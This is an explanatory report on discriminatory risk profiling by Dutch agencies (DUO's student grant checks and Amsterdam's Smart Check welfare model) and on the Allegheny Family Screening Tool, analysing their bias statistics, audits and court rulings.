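Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs) selected almost 25,000 students for home visits to check whether they lived where they claimed to. Several of these students and their lawyers suspected that DUO was selecting people by ethnic origin. Their evidence was patchy, but later statistics confirmed that DUO had disproportionately checked students with a migration background.

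DUO's grant is about €2,000 a year larger for students who live away from their parents than for those who live at home, so some students register at an address where they do not live. After press reports about this in 2009, DUO and the education ministry designed a system of checks, which started in 2012.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, describes four steps in the checks. DUO first gave every recipient of the larger grant risk points based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Younger students, vocational students and students who lived close to their parents got more points. The total, between 0 and 180, put each student in one of six risk categories.

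*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk profile as a simple rule-based algorithm. It did not use machine learning, and a clerk with a table of points could have applied it. The consultancy PwC investigated the checks for the ministry and reported in *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) that officials based the profile on practical experience and a pilot in 2010. PwC found no underlying risk analysis and no formal validation by an expert.

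In the second step, DUO staff worked down the list from the highest score and decided whom to visit. They skipped student houses, care institutions, and students who were married or had a child. They also considered whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people shared the floor space. Contracted inspectors then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. DUO judged the inspectors' report and could reclaim the money and fine the student.

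In 2017 the profile ruled out 98% of students, and staff sent inspectors to 36% of the rest. DUO concluded that about 40% of the students visited were not entitled to the larger grant.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Many people already had reason to be suspicious of such checks. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay large sums. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that the authority's approach to fraud hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority the following year. According to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*, a woman who won a court case against the student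 finance agency DUO in 2024 was also a victim of the childcare benefits scandal.

The scandal gave her good reason to distrust DUO and gave officials a reason to check DUO's profile for bias, but it could not show whether the profile was biased because it involved another agency with other rules. When the ministry looked into this in 2017, it concluded that there could be no discrimination because neither the profile nor the staff used origin or surname. In 2022, the minister asked DUO a broader question. PwC reports that DUO saw no sign of criteria derived from nationality, but DUO admitted that it could hardly judge its own unconscious bias and proposed an outside study, which never took place.

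### From the first warnings to the halt

By then DUO had also received specific warnings. A student with a Turkish background was living with his aunt when inspectors visited her in 2014. By his account, as reported in Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling*, they urged her to admit that he did not live there, saying "we see a lot of that with your kind". He wrote to DUO, received no answer, and filed a formal complaint in 2021.

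Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* reports that two lawyers, Rudolf van der Ham and Diane Pietersz, voiced similar suspicions in 2020 and 2021. DUO had sent Van der Ham's client an email accusing him of fraud, and sent the same email to 29 other students, most of them from ethnic minorities. Van der Ham asked for the risk profile but never got it. The judge thought the question was legitimate, but the client won on other grounds and did not have to repay the €10,000 DUO demanded, so nobody pursued it.

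In June 2023 the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the broadcaster NOS published an investigation into the checks. DUO responded that it had never received any signals of discrimination. When journalists confronted it with the three warnings, DUO apologised to the student and admitted it had given the warnings too little attention. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped DUO from using the profile, and it has since chosen students for checks at random. On 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination and published PwC's report, along with a first study that DUO had commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias.

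### What the court cases could show

Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that the journalists approached 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared information about 376 court cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of these cases, or 98%. Judging how surprising this is requires knowing what share of all students who received the grant had such a background, which DUO did not record.

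Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later supplied the missing figure. It counted students as having a migration background if they or a parent were born abroad. By that definition, 28.3% of recipients had a migration background in 2014. From 2015, new students in higher education could no longer get the grant, and among vocational students who received it in 2019 the share was 52.8%. If recipients with and without a migration background had gone to court at the same rate, about 106 of the 376 cases would have involved students with a migration background using the 2014 share, or about 199 using the 2019 share, both far below 367.

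The choice of baseline matters more for van der Ham's email. If 29 students were chosen at random, the chance that most would have a migration background is below 1% at the 2014 share but about 60% at the 2019 share for vocational students. "Most of them" was therefore weak evidence if the recipients were vocational students, though still a good reason to ask for the profile. A count of 27 out of 29 would have been strong evidence with either baseline.

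The 38 lawyers who shared nothing could also have distorted the result, since lawyers who suspected discrimination may have been more eager to reply. If the 38 had as many cases each as the others, they had about 447 in total. The overall share would then fall to 52.8% only if about 15% of their clients had a migration background. That is unlikely, so non-response alone probably does not explain the figure.

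A larger problem is that students who go to court are not a random sample of those whom DUO checked. A student gets there only after DUO selects them, inspectors visit, DUO imposes a penalty, and the student contests it and finds a lawyer. Students with and without a migration background could differ at any of these steps. Relative to their numbers in 2019, students with a migration background were about 36 times as likely as others to appear in the lawyers' cases. Greater willingness to sue could explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it. The court cases were therefore strong evidence that a large disparity arose somewhere between receiving a grant and going to court, but they gave little indication of where.

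### Measuring each stage

PwC had no data on individual students' origins, so it used their postcodes to compare students in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with students elsewhere. It applied the American "80% rule", under which a selection step is suspect if the majority's chance of selection is less than 80% of the minority's. The manual selection failed this test in every year examined, and the automated step failed it in some. Both groups included many students with a migration background and many without, so the comparison probably understated the disparity.

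For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (May 2024), Statistics Netherlands linked DUO's files to its own data on origin. It released only totals, such as how many students in a given risk category had a non-European background, rounded to the nearest ten, so nobody at DUO or Algorithm Audit learned any individual's origin. The data covered more than 300,000 students, including everyone who received the grant on 1 February 2014, so the main results are complete counts with no sampling error. The method counts the grandchildren of migrants as being of Dutch origin. If DUO also checked them unusually often, the true disparities were larger.

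The ratios below compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin in 2014.

| Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Profile labelled the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 |
| Student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

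An example shows how the two selection steps combined. Suppose each group has 10,000 students, and the profile labels 1,500 of those of Dutch origin and 3,000 of the others high risk, which gives the ratio of 2.0. Suppose also that staff select 2% of the high-risk students of Dutch origin and 0.4% of the low-risk ones, for a total of 30 + 34 = 64. At the same rates, they would select 60 + 28 = 88 students from the other group, only 1.4 times as many. But the audit found that the selection rate in the other group was 5.5 times as high for high-risk students and 1.8 times as high for low-risk students. Applying those ratios gives 330 plus about 50, or about 380 students. This is 5.9 times as many as in the Dutch group, close to the audit's figure of 6.2.

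Most of the disparity therefore arose in the manual selection that followed the profile's scoring. An audit of the scoring rule alone would have found a twofold difference and missed this larger effect. However, some of the 5.5 may reflect differences in score within the "high risk" band, because that band covered every score from 60 to 180 and staff started at the top of the list.

Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but this is only mildly reassuring because its study did not cover why the manual selection was so uneven. The work instructions could explain much of the unevenness. Staff skipped student houses, where residents often choose their new housemates and which, according to research that PwC cites, mostly house students without a migration background. Staff also looked for students registered with relatives, which would have singled out the student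 who lived with his aunt.

DUO could use two figures to argue that it was selecting the right students. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit, but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. Unless many of the planned visits never happened, DUO must have recorded misuse after a larger share of its visits to this group.

But the recorded misuse came from the same inspectors, so it is not an independent measure of real misuse. As early as 2013, DUO's own team noted "a certain prejudice" in the inspectors' reports in its minutes. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because the random samples that DUO drew in 2014 and 2017 were too small.

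However, PwC could use those samples to compare students who had reached the manual selection and were not misusing the grant. In neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background, staff had picked 86% of these students for a visit, compared with 63% elsewhere. The two samples together included only 615 people, but the difference was statistically significant. A higher rate of misuse cannot explain it, because none of these students had misused the grant.

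### Discrimination without data on ethnicity

The ministry overlooked proxies when it reasoned in 2017 that a process without data on origin could not discriminate. Proxies are characteristics that look neutral but correlate with a protected one, such as ethnic origin. Algorithm Audit traced the profile's bias mainly to its criteria for education and distance from parents. Students with a non-European background were more often in the lower levels of vocational education and more often lived near their parents. Statistics Netherlands had already found that when children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents leave home, they settle much closer to their parents on average than children of parents without a migration background. Age probably reduced the bias slightly, because the profile gave more points to younger students and older recipients more often had a non-European background.

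Holstege and colleagues showed how closely the three criteria are linked to origin. They ran a clustering program on the 2014 data, without information about origin, to find groups that the profile often labelled high risk. It found a group of 35,042 students who tended to be in vocational education and to live near their parents. The profile labelled half of them high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In another group, all university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. Several of the researchers work at Algorithm Audit and the data are the same, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that an auditor without data on ethnicity could have identified which groups to investigate.

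A criterion that correlates with origin can still be lawful. Under European law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for that aim. Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, so the outcome depended on whether the criteria worked.

When researchers finally tested the three criteria against the random samples of 2014 and 2017, age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education. After 2015 most recipients were vocational students, for whom none of the three criteria had proved useful. Education level is not itself a protected characteristic, as the government pointed out in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of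 parliament. Using it was still unlawful because it disadvantaged a group that the law does protect.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority came to the same conclusion. It found no objective justification for the criteria and declared DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore unlawful, according to the trade publication Computable.

### Refunds and damages

On 29 October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because the student had been selected through a discriminatory process, which left DUO without a case. Two weeks later Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that the risk-based checks had produced between 2012 and June 2023. The decision affects about 10,000 people. The Ministerie van OCW estimated the total cost at €61 million, with €47 million for the refunds and €14 million for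 carrying them out. Bruins acknowledged that some of the money would go to students who had cheated, because DUO had no lawful evidence to distinguish them from the others.

Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* reports that the first payments, about €200,000 in all, went to several dozen people who had applied for a review. DUO began the general reversals in September 2025. It expects to finish them in 2028, according to the Ministerie van OCW's April 2026 letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap*.

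In the same letter, the government accepts that the state is also liable for the harm the penalties caused, and announces a separate damages scheme. The scheme will cost about €80 million, around half of it for administration. Students who were visited but not penalised will be offered €500. Those who were penalised will be offered €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry aimed to start after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

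DUO will run the scheme itself, although some of the students questioned whether it could judge their claims objectively. The ministry argues that combining refunds and damages is more efficient, and has set aside €4 million for independent legal help. The students' doubt is reasonable given DUO's record, and legal help only partly addresses it because DUO still decides the claims.

### What DUO could have learned earlier

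The first sign of bias came in February 2010, before the checks began, when officials noticed that the draft criteria mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. PwC found that a handover document from early June of that year listed as a risk that misuse appeared to be more common among minorities. A version from later that month omitted the passage, and the reports to parliament never mentioned it. The officials had taken the pattern as evidence that minorities misused grants more often, although their own criteria could equally have produced it.

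Long before 2023, DUO could have asked Statistics Netherlands how many of the students who objected to its decisions had a non-European background. In each of the four years that Algorithm Audit examined, the share was between 79% and 85%. Students with a non-European background made up 22% of all recipients in 2014 and 48% of vocational students in 2019. People who object are not a random sample, just like people who go to court, so these figures could not have proved that selection for checks was biased. But they covered every objection in those years, not just the clients of lawyers who answered a survey, and the pattern barely changed in eight years.

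DUO would have learned much less from reading the objections. It accepted them only on paper and did not digitise them, so staff could only search for patterns by hand. When they searched eleven years of objections and appeals in 2023, they found only two that raised profiling or the method of selection, even though the bias was large. This is not surprising, since students could not see whom the inspectors had left alone, and the obvious way to contest a penalty is to prove that you live at the address.

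DUO upheld objections at the same rate whatever the student's origin. This result would have been falsely reassuring, because it doesn't show whether students were treated fairly before they objected. Suppose that 100 students of Dutch origin and 400 others object, and DUO upholds a fifth of the objections in each group. The objection procedure treats both groups alike, but four times as many students from the second group have had to go through it.

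DUO also lost one in four of the court cases over alleged misuse. That is a high rate for decisions that can cost a student thousands of euros, but it is not in itself a sign of ethnic bias, because judges mostly considered whether the evidence showed that a student lived elsewhere. Some of that evidence came from short conversations with neighbours. The rate also does not mean that a quarter of the 10,000 penalties were wrong, since students with a strong defence were probably more likely to sue.

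DUO changed its guidelines for home visits several times after losing cases in which judges criticised how particular visits had gone, but it never changed the profile in response to a ruling. Lawyers challenged the grounds for selection in two cases, in 2013 and 2014, and lost both, which may have persuaded DUO that the selection was sound. The ministry assumed that all was well because it had heard nothing to the contrary.

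The random samples of 2014 and 2017 were the best opportunity to test the profile. DUO drew them to estimate how common misuse was, and found much less of it than in the targeted checks. Officials took this as proof that the targeting worked. But a higher yield for the whole process does not show that each criterion contributes to it, or that the process treats honest students alike. DUO could have used the samples to answer the first question in 2014, as was done ten years later, and to get at least a rough answer to the second. The samples also gave reason to doubt the profile's effectiveness, since according to PwC it had passed over 74% of the students in them who were misusing the grant.

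## Why Amsterdam's welfare advisers opposed a screening model

Unlike DUO, the city of Amsterdam tested its screening model for bias before using it on real applicants. It also asked for advice from a council representing people on benefits, which told the city to stop. The city fixed some of what the council had criticised, ran a pilot in 2023, and then abandoned the model because it could not show that the model did not discriminate.

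### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The money can be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

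The city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) in 2019 to decide, in place of caseworkers, whom to refer. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

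Smart Check used a machine-learning model called an "explainable boosting machine". It learns how each input relates to the outcome and adds up the contributions, so staff can see what raised a particular score. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as proxies such as postcodes.

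The model marked an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56, as Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains. According to the public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one enforcement officer then checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the decision. Nobody could lose benefits because of a score alone, but an investigation is a burden even for applicants who are cleared.

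### The advice of March 2022

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) consisted of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. "We distrusted it from the start," she told the journalists.

Members had reasons for their opposition that predated the model. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant's home. It had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, and the childcare benefits scandal was still recent. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 dissertation on Rotterdam, cites several studies that found deep distrust of such systems among benefit recipients, who are seldom invited to help develop them. In 2021 one recipient told a Rotterdam committee that officials had searched her home, even the laundry basket, and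 wondered what they were doing with her data. Her distrust was warranted, but it could not be specific because she could not see how the city used the data.

The Participation Council could be more specific because the developers had shown it their plans in late 2021, including the model's purpose, data and bias analysis. Two more meetings followed. *Slimme Check* (2024), published on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council's input on the algorithm's design and use as valuable. In March 2022, the council formally advised against continuing.

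The council objected that it was discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud. It also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to detect a small number of irregularities, given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it criticized the city for using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

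The developers acted mainly on the first of these. They removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and reduced the total number of inputs. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, they also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. The city became more transparent too, later publishing an entry in the Algorithm Register and releasing code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked for them in 2023. But it did not follow the recommendation to stop, or act on the argument that the whole project was disproportionate. Democratic control hardly improved. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, first heard of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

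The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system and members feared another scandal. If he is right, the council's overall verdict was poor evidence about this particular model. That does not apply to its complaint about year of birth, which concerned an input that the developers could check. They evidently found the complaint persuasive, because they removed the input.

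### Why two measures of bias disagreed

In May 2022, two months after the advice, the city's analysts tested the first model and found strong bias against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model's results for people with and without Dutch nationality. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the model flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch people and 25.86% of Dutch people. By this measure, the false positive rate, the model was much harder on non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.33% of the non-Dutch and 39.60% of the Dutch. This measure, the false discovery rate, makes the model look harder on Dutch applicants.

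Lighthouse Reports also gives the share of each group that the model flagged, 53.04% and 34.58%, so we can reconstruct the results for 1,000 people in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 597 | 470 |
| Needed investigation and flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Needed no investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Needed no investigation but flagged | 177 | 137 |
| All flagged | 531 | 346 |

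Among people who needed no investigation, the model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch (177 of 403) and 26% of the Dutch (137 of 530). Among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch (177 of 531) and 40% of the Dutch (137 of 346) were flagged wrongly. The two measures give opposite results because they divide the same mistakes by different totals, and those totals differ because the records show more problems among non-Dutch applicants (60% against 47%).

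An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, makes the connection exact. With *p* for the share of a group that needs investigation, it can be written as:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × wrong flags per correct flag × share of real problems found

This gives a false positive rate of 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%, for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants. If the city had made the last two factors equal for both groups, so that flags were equally reliable and the model found the same share of real problems, the false positive rate would still have been 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, because 1.48 is 1.67 times 0.89. The reliability of flags, the share of problems found and the false positive rate cannot all be equal for the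 two groups unless problems are equally common in both or the model makes no mistakes.

The actual ratio of the false positive rates was 1.70, so different shares of recorded problems would be enough to produce nearly all of it. This supports *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. If one group really does have more faulty applications, a higher false positive rate may not mean that anyone treated the group unfairly.

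However, the 60% and 47% come from caseworkers' and investigators' judgements, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had wrongly recorded a problem for just 33 (about 9%) of the 354 non-Dutch people in the second row, and made no such mistakes about Dutch people, the false discovery rates would be equal. With any more such mistakes, both measures would show the model to be harder on non-Dutch applicants.

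The city chose another measure, the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of the whole group, which was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear this harm equally, whereas the false discovery rate mainly concerns the model's efficiency. That choice is defensible, but the measure that matters most to honest applicants is the share of them who are flagged. If the city had brought both groups to 15% on its chosen measure, the model would still have flagged 37% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong, compared with 28% of Dutch ones.

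### The reweighted model and the pilot

To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, the records contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigation, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives about 50 in both groups. Among those who needed no investigation, counting each of the 60 Western people as 0.83 and each of the 40 non-Western people as 1.25 also gives about 50 in both. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the training data, so the model is less likely to rely on inputs that merely indicate nationality.

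This worked on the test data. The first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and that gap nearly disappeared. The city's tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the identity. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, but the city had not checked the results for parents.

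Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials of this sort of problem in a letter. He pointed out that correcting the average for migrants would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. His warning was narrower than the Participation Council's objections and easier to test. The result for parents only partly supports it, because he was writing about combinations of characteristics rather than single ones.

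The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model also referred too many people. More than half of the cases it was trained on needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced referrals, but the low threshold does not explain why the errors had moved from one group to another.

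### Where the accounts differ

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* states that the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, but the newsroom's own methodology, the joint investigation and the city all date the announcement to late November 2023. The 2024 date is almost certainly a mistake.

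The disagreement about performance matters more. Openresearch.amsterdam writes that the model appeared to do better than the old method and that the number of false positives fell. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely than before to uncover a problem. These accounts can hardly both be true. If caseworkers refer 100 people and are wrong about 50, a model that refers 130 and is right equally often will be wrong about 65.

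Lighthouse Reports is more convincing here because it describes its tests and published the underlying totals, while the city's page gives no figures. But its numbers are not fully independent of the city, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. City staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals, and they could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. It is also unclear what the model was compared with. The joint investigation describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the methodology, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, which made a direct comparison impossible.

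The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the analysis inconclusive, while Lighthouse Reports writes that bias had reappeared in the opposite direction. Both may be fair, given so few applications. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, the model would have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. On the same assumptions, a test would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

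De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the pilot's pace, that would have added between 3,800 and 6,400 applications, depending on whose dates for the pilot are right. The request was statistically reasonable, but it would have meant thousands more people applying for welfare while the city was still finding out whether its model discriminated.

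### How well the advice held up

The Participation Council was right that the city could not rule out bias. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The May 2022 test had also confirmed that a model trained on past investigations could disadvantage vulnerable groups, but the council had no access to that result when it gave its advice. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the pilot's outcome, and said her group had opposed the system partly because it might discriminate.

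But the council had not predicted the bias that appeared in the pilot. Its example was year of birth, which the developers had removed, and nothing in its published grounds suggests that a model would wrongly flag too many women or Dutch nationals. Crediting the council with foreseeing this would mean counting any bias, in any direction, as confirmation. Almost every screening process is likely to show some difference between groups, so a general warning of bias is nearly certain to come true and gives an auditor little help in deciding what to check.

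The proportionality objection would apply even to an unbiased model, so removing variables doesn't answer it. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, scoring 1,000 applicants means profiling 970 honest people to find 30 dishonest ones.

The city had a reasonable reply. Someone already read every application, and the model used information about addresses, assets, income and earlier benefits that the welfare office needed anyway. Honest mistakes can put people in debt just as fraud can, so the 3% figure understates what a good model might usefully find. Most importantly, a model that referred fewer people would have been less intrusive for honest applicants. But this reply depends on the model being more accurate than the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right that the model led to more investigations and hardly better results, the pilot strengthened the council's case even if the apparent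 bias was due to chance.

De Zwart raised both concerns in his formal recommendation to the city in November 2023. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. Dutch law also treats privacy as separate from discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the SyRI fraud detection system was unlawful because it violated the right to private life. SyRI combined many more data sources than Smart Check, so the ruling does not settle whether Smart Check was lawful. But it shows that an objection like the council's can succeed without evidence of bias.

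Other critics reject this use of risk scores altogether. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and wants public bodies to stop using it even before a ban takes effect, according to van Trigt's (2026) report *Amnesty International* in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. No test result would satisfy that demand. The Participation Council came close to this position when it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, although its 3% figure was an argument about costs and benefits.

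The developers treated the advice much like a tester's report and corrected the faults they could, which probably improved the model. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in the model's development. That description is too generous, because the council advised abandoning the model and stopped taking part after six months. The changes met one of its objections and partly met another, but the council remained opposed.

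### The return to caseworkers

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The stated reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

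The caseworkers who resumed the selection could not have met that standard either. While training the model, the city had also measured the caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision in favour of a biased process. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, as her group had always said, but she did not consider this an argument for the model. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to address the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and its distrust of people on benefits.

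The model's errors in the pilot fell on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors. This may be a coincidence, or it may result from how the city counted mistakes. The city counted a flag as wrong when investigators found no problem. If investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than others, those groups would seem to be wrongly flagged more often, whether a caseworker or a model had chosen them. The bias would then be in the investigations, and replacing the model would not remove it.

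Random checks could help to find out, because they show what investigators conclude about people whom nobody had singled out. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, apparently a draft of a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that bias could not be prevented entirely because every person has it, and announced a pilot that would add random checks to those based on specific signals. The letter also reports 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people between 2021 and 2023. The city did not sort these complaints by subject, and since 2020 only four had the word "discrimination" in their description, so they could not have revealed the pattern that the city found when it measured its caseworkers' errors. A promised report on human bias in the welfare process had been postponed several times by the time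 the joint investigation appeared in June 2025.

The city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, citing an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) does not mention Smart Check. In it, the city promises a new arrangement and says that until then it will consult organisations that represent people on benefits, with no ordinance requiring it to do so. On 17 April, the city council endorsed the decision to end Smart Check, as the Participation Council had recommended two years earlier.

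## Disputed child welfare risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a screening model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Parents, lawyers and researchers have objected to the tool for much of that time, and the county has responded with evaluations and rebuttals. The dispute continues, partly because many of the objections are to the child welfare agency itself, and improving the software would not resolve them.

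### What the score predicts

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters only for the remaining reports, such as those about poor hygiene or bad housing. The tool estimates the chance that the county will place each child in foster care within two years.

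The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published an audit of the tool in 2023. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* explains that the developers converted the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 by dividing past cases into twenty bands of equal size. A score of 20 means that a child's estimate would have been in the top 5% for reports made between 2010 and 2014. The county removes fewer than half of the children who receive this score.

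The screener sees one result for the whole family, based on the highest score of any child in the report. If that score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it. If every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the tool recommends against an investigation. In all other cases, the screener decides without a recommendation. The ACLU gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The default would be to investigate this family even if the call was only about the 5-year-old. County policy already required staff to assess every child in a report, which is a good reason to calculate all three scores but not to show only the highest.

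The scores draw on an unusually large set of public records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes the county's description of a system that links 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and jail bookings. An Associated Press report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023), also lists birth records, probation records and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Families who pay privately for treatment mostly do not appear in these records.

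The county has replaced the model several times. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates version 2 to December 2018. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that part because, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Version 3 was in use when the ACLU published its audit. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, confirms that the tool is still in use but gives no version number. It also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Unless the county has since changed the model to predict something other than removal, this description is misleading, because the agency decides which children to remove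 and can remove a child who was safe or miss one who was not.

### Objections to the agency and to the model

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops held in the United States in 2018 with 83 people, including families who had dealt with child welfare agencies, agency staff and service providers. It found that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to participants' discomfort with algorithmic decisions. Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who co-wrote the paper, had led the development of the Allegheny tool. The paper proposed greater transparency and better communication, in line with the perception-problem view. But explaining the model more clearly does not remove the cause of people's discomfort if they are uncomfortable because they distrust the agency.

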